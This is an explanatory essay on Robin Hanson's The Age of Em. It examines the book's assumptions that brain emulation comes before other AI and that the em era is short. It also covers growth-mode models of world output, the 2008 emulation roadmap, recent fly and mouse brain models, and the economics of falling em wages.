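# The core assumptions of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em: brain emulation before other AI, a short era, and standard social science

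## Uploads first and a short era: the arguments of 1994 to 2000

*The Age of Em* (2016), by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes an economy in which software copies of human brains do nearly all the work. Hanson calls such a copy an em, short for emulation. To make one, engineers would scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then run a computer model that passes signals in the same pattern. A good enough model would behave as that person would, and an employer could talk to it and give it a job. This technique, called whole brain emulation, requires cheap and fast computers, detailed brain scans, and a model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.

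Because an em is software, its owner can copy it, store it, or speed it up by paying for more hardware. We therefore need to distinguish objective time, which is calendar time, from subjective time, which is what the em experiences. An em running at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson calls a kilo-em and treats as typical, would experience about two years and nine months in one calendar day.

The book rests on four assumptions. The first is that software can emulate a human brain. The second is that emulation arrives before other AI, the kind people make by writing or training software, reaches human level. The third is that the era that follows lasts only a year or two by the calendar before something else replaces it. The fourth is that today's standard economics, physics and sociology are good enough to describe life in that era. The second and third assumptions are much older than the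 book. Hanson set out the second in a magazine article in 1994, and the third grew out of a study of economic history that he wrote between 1998 and 2000.

### Porting a brain without understanding it

Hanson published *If Uploads Come First* in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994, after nine years of AI research. He used the word "upload" for what he calls an "em" in the book. He argued that the brain is among the most complex systems known, so understanding it may take a long time compared with other technical progress, and that designing an intelligent system from scratch may be just as slow. Meanwhile, computers keep getting faster, so a machine could have the raw power of a brain before anyone knows how to write the program for it.

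An upload could be made without knowing how to write an intelligent program. Suppose researchers learn to model small units of the brain (a synapse, a cell, a cluster of cells) well enough to predict how each unit's state changes when signals reach it. Hanson argued that such a model has to exist, because ordinary physics and chemistry are local and finite and because small disturbances do not stop a brain from working, though he allowed that it might be hard to find. Technicians would then take a brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run all the unit models together. The combined model should respond to the world much as the original brain did, even if no one can say why. Hanson compared this to porting software, where a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without understanding what the program does.

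The rest of the argument is economic. As long as no other AI can replace people, human skill stays valuable, and uploads would have it. Investors would pay to create uploads as soon as the uploads could earn enough to cover their costs, so the change would be sudden. Competition between copies would push wages down.

Hanson made all of this conditional on AI being hard. The section containing the argument is titled "If A.I. Is Hard", and in a footnote he described the difficulty of AI as his own impression, one that many AI researchers did not share. In another footnote he wondered whether the hardware of 1994 might already be enough for a slow AI that interacted little with the physical world, such as an artificial contract lawyer. In a third he noted that his advice on saving would work equally well if AI came before uploads.

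The porting analogy is a good one, but while it shows that emulation can skip one kind of understanding, it doesn't show that scanners and cell models will be ready early. The article offers little support for that claim beyond a reference to a 1989 technical report by Ralph Merkle. Hanson also contrasted porting only with direct programming. He did not consider training a network on data, a third route that also produces abilities nobody had to write down.

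In the article, Hanson wrote that the upload era would end when human-level AI became affordable, or when people understood the brain well enough to redesign it. He did not say how many years it would last, only that it might feel long to fast uploads.

### Two million years in three exponentials

Hanson took a number for the era's length from economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until 2000), he proposed that the world economy spends most of its time in growth modes, which are long periods of roughly constant exponential growth. Occasionally, a faster mode that has been growing unnoticed inside the old economy becomes large enough to take over.

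The data were 54 estimates of total world product from two million B.C. to the end of the twentieth century, most of them from a series by the economic historian Brad De Long. The estimates for the distant past are in effect population figures, since people lived close to subsistence and output rose and fell with their number.

Hanson first tried adding exponentials together. Four of them fitted well, with an average error of 1.8 percent, but one had a doubling time of 58 years and corresponded to no recognisable era. It seemed to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. He therefore replaced the sum with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly stand in for each other, the constant elasticity of substitution or CES form:

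C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs of the old mode and the new one, each growing exponentially, and the power a sets how abruptly the second takes over. When a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. When a is very large, C is whichever of the two is bigger, so the switch is instant. As a falls towards zero, the handover becomes more gradual. To get three modes, Hanson combined hunting with farming and then combined the result with industry. The best fit put a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, a sharp change, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry, a was 0.094, a very slow change. The fit's average error was 1.7 percent.

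| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest part | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size, for comparison | 34 million years | 550 million B.C. | unknown | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million B.C. | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 B.C. | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | A.D. 2020 | about 145 times | more than 9.2 |

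If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three speed-ups in the table, its forecast doubling time is industry's 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, divided by that factor. The paper's results are 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, so the 6.3-year figure looks odd. His explanation, which he repeated in a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, was that the industrial transition is unfinished and growth is still rising slowly towards its true industrial rate. That explanation now looks weaker, because the doubling time has since moved further from 6.3 years. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

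The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks also depends on choosing the CES fit. The same calculation on the four-exponential fit, which matches the data almost as well, gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list announcement from June, Hanson (1998) had given a range of one month to four years. At four years per doubling, eight doublings would take 32 years, so the era would not be short.

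Hanson checked both versions by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the following century, when world product grew 37-fold. The four-exponential fit predicted 35-fold growth. The CES fit, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold because it placed the industrial takeover around 2060. It did recover nearly the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, and he concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates. The test was fairly easy, though, because industry was well under way by 1900 and a forecaster only had to extend its growth, whereas nobody has data on the mode after industry.

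### Factories that make their own workers

The book supports fast growth with a second estimate that does not depend on prehistory. Factories today can produce their own mass in equipment within a few weeks to a few months. In his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson explains that the whole economy does not double that fast because machines need workers, who take decades to raise. Adding machines to a fixed workforce brings less and less extra output, so the pace of innovation limits growth. If factories can also make the workers, the supply of labor no longer holds growth to that pace.

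Economists call this an AK model. Output is a constant A times the stock of capital K, where K now includes labour. Doubling capital therefore doubles output, and reinvesting output in more capital keeps the economy growing exponentially at a steady rate, even without new ideas. For the economy to double every month, capital would have to produce new capital, net of wear, at a continuous rate of about 69 percent per month.

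That is much harder for a whole economy than for a single factory with suppliers already in place. A new factory needs steel, and steel needs ore and electricity, so the mines and power stations have to grow too. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates how fast the whole economy could double, using American government tables of what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. With robots and computers replacing all human labour and no other technical progress, the fastest sustainable doubling time is about a year, or around two years if people consume a moderate share of the output. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, which allows for cheaper short-lived equipment and faster production methods, lowers the estimate to between four and eight months. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also tentatively estimated a doubling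 time of about a year for self-replicating robots with current physical technology.

An earlier model of Hanson's is slower still. In his paper on machine intelligence, as quoted in a reader's comment under his post *Testing My Growth Model*, world product grows 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months.

An em economy would presumably have better factories than today's, and *The Industrial Explosion*, the summary of Davidson and Hadshar's study on Forethought's website, allows for physical labour eventually doubling in days or weeks. But the case for a one-month doubling time now has to assume that further progress, because present-day manufacturing is not fast enough.

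### From doublings to "a year or two"

In the growth-mode paper, hunting and farming each lasted about 8 to 9 doublings. If each doubling takes 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, that many doublings take 10 to 21 weeks, well short of the book's year or two. With monthly doublings, an era of a year or two would need 12 to 24 of them, more than either hunting or farming had.

The book uses different, rounder figures. The foraging economy doubles every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000 and the industrial economy every 15. Each era lasts seven to ten doublings, and growth speeds up by a factor of 64 to 256 (six to eight doublings) at each transition. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives a new doubling time of 3 to 12 weeks. Ten doublings at that pace take between seven months and a little over two years, and Hanson writes that the new economy might double ten times within a year or two. Nearly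 all of the gap therefore comes from using 15 years for the industrial doubling time instead of 6.3. The slower figure is a larger number to divide, and it also makes the jump from farming to industry look only about half as large. The rounding is not always careful. The summary on the book's website pairs doubling times of less than a month with a duration of a year or two, which is consistent only if the era has more than a dozen doublings.

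Hanson reached the same length by another argument, which ties the third assumption to the second. Some readers told him that ems might come first but that other AI would follow within hours. He answered in *Researcher Returns Diminish* by counting economic doublings instead of years. He estimated that, at past rates, non-emulation AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. Three centuries at 15 years per doubling is twenty doublings. If ems arrive halfway through, ten remain, and at one a month they take ten months. If half of em growth comes from building more ems and the rest from innovation, twenty doublings are needed instead of ten. Faster growth also speeds up AI research, so the era takes less calendar time but the same number of doublings.

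The objection to this is that ems could concentrate on AI research. A million excellent researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, might seem able to finish three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. Hanson replied that an em at that speed costs at least a million times as much to run, so the economy would have to grow enormously before it could afford them. He added that where people have measured it, research progress rises more like the square root of the number of researchers. His reply rebuts the tenth-of-a-second scenario but doesn't support the estimate of two to four centuries. If that estimate is much too high, few doublings are left.

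The era would feel long to the ems themselves. A kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, would experience 1,000 years in one calendar year. For it, the book's era would last one or two millennia, and even the earlier paper's 10 to 21 weeks would last between 200 and 400 years. An economy that doubled every month would take 83 subjective years to double, so it would seem to these ems to grow far more slowly than ours does to us. If slower factories stretched each doubling to a year, ten doublings would take a decade of calendar time, or ten thousand subjective years.

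### Few transitions and rival curves

The forecast depends on three speed-ups, two of which are calculated using the hunting doubling time of 224,000 years. For everything before 10,000 B.C., Hanson had two population estimates: ten thousand people at about two million B.C., and half a million at a date he coded as 750,000 B.C. A large error in either estimate would change both of those speed-ups. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* he lengthened the series by adding genomes, which he said had doubled every half billion years for the past ten billion. That is more than twice the age of the Earth, so this addition assumes that life began somewhere else.

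In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel used long-run data to test a different hypothesis, that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found the early data too poor to support strong conclusions, and his regression on population up to 1700 could not rule out exponential growth. That result is somewhat favorable to Hanson, but Garfinkel also thought it likely that growth before modern times was messy, with no steady rate in any era.

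The idea Garfinkel was testing goes back at least to 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for it, arguing that more people have more ideas, and better technology then supports more people. On this view, growth has been one long acceleration rather than a series of modes. AI Impacts, a research group, read De Long's figures the same way in *Historical economic growth trends*, finding that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy.

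Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) is the most careful version. He set the growth rate proportional to output raised to a power B and added random shocks. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is above zero, each doubling is quicker than the last and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Using data from 10,000 B.C. onward, he estimated B at 0.55, with output most likely to reach infinity around 2047. He read the result as a sign that the system is unstable and did not expect output to actually become infinite.

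With B at 0.55, each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. If an em economy followed that curve, then once it had doubled in a month, all its later doublings, up to some physical limit, would fit into about the next two months. It would have no period of steady monthly growth like the one The Age of Em describes.

Roodman's curve fits most of history well, but it fits the last two centuries, which matter most here, poorly. In his account for Open Philanthropy, he reported that world output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the model predicted from earlier data, while growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than it predicted. A sudden jump followed by a long steady stretch looks like a growth mode, so Hanson's picture fits this period better. Roodman also noted that a series of ever-faster modes, if it continued, would end in a singularity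 too. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky accepted that there is no strong reason for modes to follow any regular pattern, and called Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do. He thought both models point to a dramatic acceleration this century.

Hanson has never claimed much certainty for the numbers, and he admits in the book that the predictions are fantastic and come from a few poorly understood data points. He defended them in the growth-mode paper by arguing that an equally accurate forecast made before farming or before industry would have sounded just as absurd. He expected growth to come in modes because some ways of growing may be impossible until an economy passes a certain size or density.

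Hanson proposed two tests. In *Testing My Growth Model* he predicted that within a century or so the economy would shift, over five years, to doubling every month or faster. The second test concerns the past. If farming arrived the way industry did, growth should have sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. Hanson cited archaeologists' reports of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but Kremer or Roodman would also expect them, so they don't distinguish separate growth modes from continuous acceleration.

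Hanson's forecast has become easier to meet over time. His article *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) still predicted that the transition would come within the next century and that the economy would double every month or faster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critique, quotes a later statement in which he allows a few centuries for the transition to begin and a decade for it to run, with the economy doubling "every few months or faster".

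## The 2008 roadmap for emulating a brain, and progress since

Hanson's 1994 article left open how soon anyone could build an emulation. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a two-day workshop on the engineering, which Hanson attended. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the results into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, which sets out what must be true for the first assumption of *The Age of Em* to hold.

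The 2008 roadmap distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a brain's outward behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a book-length update of the roadmap, illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone. Hanson's ems have to be emulations in this sense, because much of what an employer pays for is skill that the worker never wrote down.

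Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into scanning, translation and simulation. Scanning includes preserving, slicing and imaging the brain. In translation, software traces the cells, finds the synapses and estimates how each one behaves. Simulation runs the finished model, which also needs at least a rough body and environment.

The roadmap also assumes that brain activity is computable, or that any uncomputable part makes no difference to behaviour. It assumes that researchers can model the brain's components accurately without having to understand the whole, which is also Hanson's porting argument. Finally, it assumes that the model will fit on a computer that someone can build, and that simulating the brain and some parts of the body is enough to reproduce behaviour.

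The most important assumption is scale separation, which means that a model can get a system's large-scale behaviour right without including its smallest parts. Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and fades without following each atom, but in a turbulent fluid small eddies keep changing the large flow. If the brain is like a turbulent fluid, a model that leaves out the small scales will go wrong, and emulation is infeasible. Hanson had pointed out that brains survive small disturbances, but Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so small effects do sometimes grow. They answer that brains are noisy anyway, so an emulation may drift from the original as long as it stays within the range of things the original might have done.

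### Eleven levels of detail

Nobody knew at what scale the separation occurs, if it does, so the roadmap sets out eleven levels of detail. Levels 1 to 3 describe the brain as modules, regions and averaged groups of neurons. Level 4 describes individual neurons and their firing. Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into many small compartments and tracks the ion channels, currents and voltages in each. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules, levels 7 to 9 add proteins, level 10 follows single molecules, and level 11 is quantum mechanics.

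In an informal poll, most of the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two people were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9. The list of participants has only thirteen names. The group agreed that levels 4 to 6 would need a scan at a resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.

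The roadmap has a separate scale for success. At level 3 the model produces brain-like activity, such as sleep rhythms. At level 4 it behaves and learns like a generic human, and at level 5 it is recognisably one particular person, with most of that person's memories and skills. At level 6a it can fill a social role, such as a job. Hanson's economy needs 6a, but Sandberg and Bostrom mainly examined levels 1 to 5 and set aside level 6, along with questions about consciousness and personal identity. A model with a lawyer's memories and skills could presumably practise law, but they wrote that it is not obvious how the criteria relate to one another, and their dates are not estimates of when an em could hold a job.

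### When $1 million buys a brain

For level 5 of detail, the computing estimate is a short multiplication:

10^15 compartments × 10^3 operations per step × 10^4 steps per second = 10^22 operations per second

Sandberg and Bostrom then estimated when $1 million would buy that much computing. They got 2033 if performance per dollar rose tenfold every 3.7 years, the trend for supercomputers, and 2068 if it rose tenfold every 6.4 years, the trend for ordinary computers. A project with $1 billion could have the hardware 11 years sooner on the first trend and 19 years sooner on the second.

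The 2033 date does not match their own formula. In an appendix they estimate that supercomputers in 2008 performed about 10 million operations per second per dollar, so a million dollars bought about 10^13 operations per second. That is a billion times too little, and nine tenfold improvements at 3.7 years each would take until 2041. The 2033 date fits a machine costing about $100 million, the price of Roadrunner, the supercomputer they used for calibration.

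Actual prices have stayed much closer to the slow trend. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs 1.74×10^18 operations per second, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that such a machine typically costs $600 million.

| | Operations per second per dollar, 2024 | Year when $1 million buys 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 supercomputer trend | 216 billion | 2041 (printed as 2033) |
| 2008 ordinary-computer trend | 1.1 billion | 2068 |
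| El Capitan, extended at the rate since Roadrunner | 2.9 billion | about 2067 |

Chips designed for AI are faster but do less precise arithmetic. Colossus, a cluster that the company xAI built from 100,000 such chips, could in theory exceed 10^20 operations per second, which is a hundredth of the level 5 figure.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrophysiological models are enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, with small mammals one or two decades earlier. On the slow trend, this timeline holds only for a project that spends about $1 billion on the computer. Such a machine might run the first emulation, but Hanson's transition begins when investors can make money from ems, and few workers would earn enough to cover the cost of a billion-dollar computer. The estimate is also for a brain running at normal speed. A kilo-em needs a thousand times as many operations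 per second, which adds 19 years on the slow trend.

But 10^22 may be far too high. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 10^19 operations per second, which the largest AI clusters already exceed on paper. The harder problem now is storing the model and moving data around it. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of a leading supercomputer of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

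### Worms and flies

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to immediately attempting to emulate an invertebrate. Their milestones start with a simple organism such as the worm *C. elegans*, followed by an invertebrate that can learn, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a human. By December 2026 nobody had completed an emulation of the worm.

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has some 300 neurons. Biologists published its connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections, in 1986, and have since mapped about ten worms. One of the most complete models, BAAIWorm (2024), contains 136 of the neurons, each divided into small compartments. In a simulated body, it zigzags towards a chemical as a real worm does, but it does not cover the worm's other behaviours. The connectome does not show how strong the synapses are, so the model's builders adjusted the strengths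 until the network's activity resembled recordings from live worms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm model includes neuropeptides, a large family of signalling molecules that change how neurons respond.

Progress on the fruit fly has been more impressive. The FlyWire project mapped an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and people spent 33 person-years correcting the mapping software's errors. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model in 2024. They used very simple neurons, took the number of synapses in each connection from the map, and relied on earlier predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit. They fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, which they used for the whole brain. They adjusted it until stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts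 fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

The team then compared 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming with experiments on real flies, and 91 percent were right, even though the model has only one fitted number. But the model cannot learn, has no direct electrical connections between cells, and treats dopamine and serotonin as simply excitatory. Its neurons are also silent until something stimulates them.

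In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly walking and grooming under the control of a brain model. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's figures of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly describes a work in progress that builds on other groups' models. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* explains that Eon joined a connectome, part of the fly's visual system and an existing body model, then used reinforcement learning to make the combination walk.

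This makes the walking weak evidence. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network attached to the body this way might also produce a walking fly. Repeating the training with the connections shuffled would test this, but Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to do it. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, largely agreed, saying that the fly is "not a full blown copy". Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the fly cannot form memories. The same article says the embodied fly's behaviour is 91 percent accurate, but that figure matches the result of Shiu's 2024 tests of the model without a body.

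The maps have kept improving. In June 2026, *Nature* published a map of the fly's nervous system that traces its links with the rest of the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. In September, a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system set off a craze for making virtual flies play video games. That map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demo's creator admitted that his fly was overtrained on one track and could not play others.

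### Mice and people

The largest dense map of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. The MICrONS consortium recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse was alive, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. The volume holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had checked and corrected only about 1,700 of the neurons' long output fibres.

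Models of the mouse brain also cover only parts of it. The Allen Institute modeled a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, which reproduced average firing rates and the cells' preferences for lines at certain angles. The institute inferred the wiring from several datasets, so the model does not copy any individual mouse's brain. Another group trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings, and it can predict how real neurons respond to films that were not in its training data. By the 2008 definition, this network is a simulation rather than an emulation, because it uses no wiring diagram.

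In humans, researchers have mapped one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of a brain. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, and the original release included 104 that people had proofread. Researchers at Fudan University in China have nevertheless run a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. They estimated its wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show individual cells, then tuned the model until its activity resembled that of one volunteer's brain. This tested computers more than neuroscience. The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, mostly because of delays in passing messages between chips. A kilo-em has to run 1,000 times faster than a real brain.

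### The price of a scan

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million. It estimated that proofreading, in which people check the software's tracing of each neuron, would cost another $7 to $21 billion. Schons, who led the 2025 report and cites these figures in his essay, now thinks mapping a mouse brain could take about five years and cost $100 million.

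He gives three reasons. Technicians can swell brain tissue with a polymer until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can also label each neuron with its own combination of proteins to make it easier to trace. And Google's PATHFINDER program cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading bill by 80 still leaves $90 to $260 million, so reaching $100 million would also require cheaper imaging. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. That estimate seems safer, since nobody has yet used the protein labels on anything as large as a whole brain.

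A human brain is roughly a thousand times larger. Schons extrapolates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) also uses $100 billion as its budget threshold for a human map, or a little over $1 per neuron. Recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron, down from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm.

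Schons suggests that a complete emulation would take around $100 million and three to eight years for a fly or a young fish, about $1 billion for a mouse in the 2030s, and tens of billions for a human by the late 2040s. The human budget is smaller than his price for the scan alone, so it would be enough only if scanning became much cheaper. He acknowledges that the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that. A high price per scan would be less of an obstacle for an em economy than for medicine, because one scan can supply any number of copies.

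### Can structure reveal function?

The main technical objection is that even a perfect map might not be enough to emulate a brain. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but few of the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron fires. Sandberg and Bostrom listed this among their main uncertainties and set a milestone of showing that a scan can reveal everything the model needs.

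The best evidence for the objection comes from the worm. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate its neurons and measured how signals spread across 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, because some chemical messages travel outside the synapses. Fitting a model to recordings does not fully solve the problem, since different settings can produce the same activity. In mice, microscopes cannot image individual cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres, so nobody can record the whole brain. Researchers will have to infer much of its function from its structure.

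Schons replies that the worm is a poor test. A crawling worm swings its head and twists its body, so even the best recordings capture only half its neurons, and modellers have never had the data they need. This explains the failure, but Schons also concedes by it that four decades with a wiring diagram were not enough.

Models of the fly offer a better reply. Most of the predictions from Shiu's model were right, and it used little more than wiring, though it was tested on two circuits that biologists already understood well. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues went further in 2024 with a model of the fly's visual system. They took the connections from the map and found the missing cell properties by training the model to detect motion. Its neurons developed the same direction preferences as real ones, and the results depended strongly on having the right wiring. Eon's fly lacks this kind of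 check. But the method is a problem for the porting argument, because the researchers had to know what the circuit was for to train the model, and nobody knows that for much of the human brain.

The long-term plan is to learn the rules that link structure to function in small animals and then apply them to large ones. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus have recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a single young zebrafish and then scanned the same fish. Swelling the tissue also helps, because dyes can then show which proteins are at each synapse. One team has imaged more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain. Schons calls the step from structure to activity in larger brains speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

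Even if that works, the rules would describe what a type of neuron usually does, and an em also needs one person's memories. The 2008 roadmap proposes a good test, which is to train a snail or an insect, scan it, and see whether the emulation remembers its training. None of the models described here has been tested this way, and the current definition of success does not require it. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a "minimal" emulation by its wiring, cell types, coverage and timing, and does not require it to learn.

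Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many individuals. A generic human emulation would have to be taught a profession. At kilo-em speed, twenty years of upbringing and education would take about a week, if the model could learn as a brain does.

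## The 2016 book: standard social science applied to emulations

Hanson set these technical questions aside in *The Age of Em*, assumed that ems exist and are cheap, and asked what kind of society they would form. In the book's *Introduction*, he notes that most people who discuss ems argue over whether they are possible or conscious, or use them to tell stories. The few who consider the social effects tend to describe a heaven or a hell, or invent new social sciences. Hanson wanted to apply "today's standard academic consensus science" and to be unusual only in his choice of question.

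### Cheap ems, then the textbooks

Hanson applies the disciplines in order, from those with the most theory to those that rely mostly on data. Physics and electrical engineering come first, then economics and business, then sociology and psychology. He combines the results into one consistent scenario. Where theory doesn't determine a number, he picks either the most likely value or a simple one that makes the next step easier to analyse.

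He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview he gave while writing the book, he said he did this partly because such a world is easier to analyse and partly because places with cautious rules would lose out to the few that let ems work freely. He means the scenario as a baseline for what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it.

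A scenario with this many details is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If ten independent guesses each have an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 percent. Hanson keeps most sections independent of one another, so a mistake about em romance doesn't undermine the chapter on cooling pipes. But nearly every section depends on a few shared assumptions, and the most important is that ems remain psychologically human.

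### Why an em would still need a break

Hanson extends his 1994 porting argument to say that people who copy a mind without understanding it can't usefully reorganise it. Engineers will find only a limited set of useful tweaks, so ems stay near the range of human variation and research on people applies to them.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, quotes a typical example. Mental fatigue lowers people's performance by about 0.1 percent per minute, and rest restores about 1 percent per minute, so workers need to spend roughly a tenth of the day on breaks and can't go much more than an hour without one. Ems would tire as people do, unlike other software, so Hanson concludes that many em tasks will be designed to last about an hour. An employer could copy a rested em, have the copy do one task, and then end it or retire it to a slow, cheap life.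 Hanson calls such a copy a spur.

The assumption is weaker than it looks, because building an em may require much understanding, as modelling the fly's visual system did. If so, whoever can build an em may also know how to change it. Tom West, commenting on Caplan's review on the economics website Econlib, said he could not imagine emulation arriving without a vastly better understanding of the brain's components. He thought the builders would then remove self-awareness and keep the intellect. Hanson answered that we don't know of a "self-awareness" part that we could remove and leave the rest working. That is true today, but West was talking about what people would know by the time they could build ems.

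### How wages fall

The book's central economic claim is that em wages fall close to the cost of running an em. This resembles Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that if population can grow faster than output, wages sink towards subsistence. An em population can grow as fast as factories make computers, which is much faster than human populations grow.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an em running at human speed costs $10,000 a year in hardware, energy and cooling. Training the first em lawyer costs $500,000, but its copies share that cost and each works for ten years. Clients take their most valuable cases to a lawyer first, so as the number of lawyers grows, each additional lawyer does less valuable work and the going wage falls.

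| Em lawyers | Yearly wage | Yearly cost per em, with its share of training | Gain from one more copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $10,050 | $89,950 |
| 10,000 | $40,000 | $10,005 | $29,995 |
| 100,000 | $12,000 | about $10,000 | about $2,000 |
| 150,000 | $10,000 | about $10,000 | none |

As long as the last column is above zero, someone can make money by creating another lawyer. Running the ems faster doesn't change this, because a kilo-em does 1,000 times as much work per year and costs 1,000 times as much.

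If all the good lawyers were copies of one person, they could agree to stop copying and keep the wage high. The wage formula Hanson gave to io9 therefore includes, besides hardware and shared training, the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Suppose the second-best lawyer takes twice as long over each case. It needs $20,000 to do what the best one does in a year, so the best can charge almost $20,000 before losing the work. The more people engineers have scanned, the closer the second-best lawyer is likely to be to the best. Hanson estimates that once there are 1,000 useful tweaks and scans of 1,000 people competing for jobs, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In this example that means no more than about $40,000.

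Talent stops earning a premium, because a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a dull one. In a passage Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson points out that we hire fewer lawyers relative to janitors because lawyers are expensive. Ems in a similar situation would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Biological humans could not live on em wages and would need investments or charity. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AI in general.

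The same passage gives two conditions for low wages. Enough ems must be willing to copy themselves into new jobs, and they must not organise to avoid competing with each other. The first is easy to meet, since each occupation needs only a few willing candidates and their copies will be willing too. Organising would be hard, because a union of em lawyers would need to include every scanned person who could learn law.

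Governments could also limit copying. In a 2006 email debate with James Hughes, a bioethicist who had attacked his 1994 article, Hanson said that wages could stay far above the cost of an upload only if someone prevented the vast majority of uploads from existing. A minimum wage in one country would put it at a disadvantage and tempt employers to run hidden copies. A global limit would work, but Hanson thinks the surveillance it requires would be hard to manage. Detection would be a little easier if, as he expects, ems crowd into a few cities that give off enough heat to drive winds into the clouds. That heat would make an illegal city easy to spot, but it would not reveal a few thousand extra copies inside a legal one. Getting every government to agree to a limit would be harder than detecting violations.

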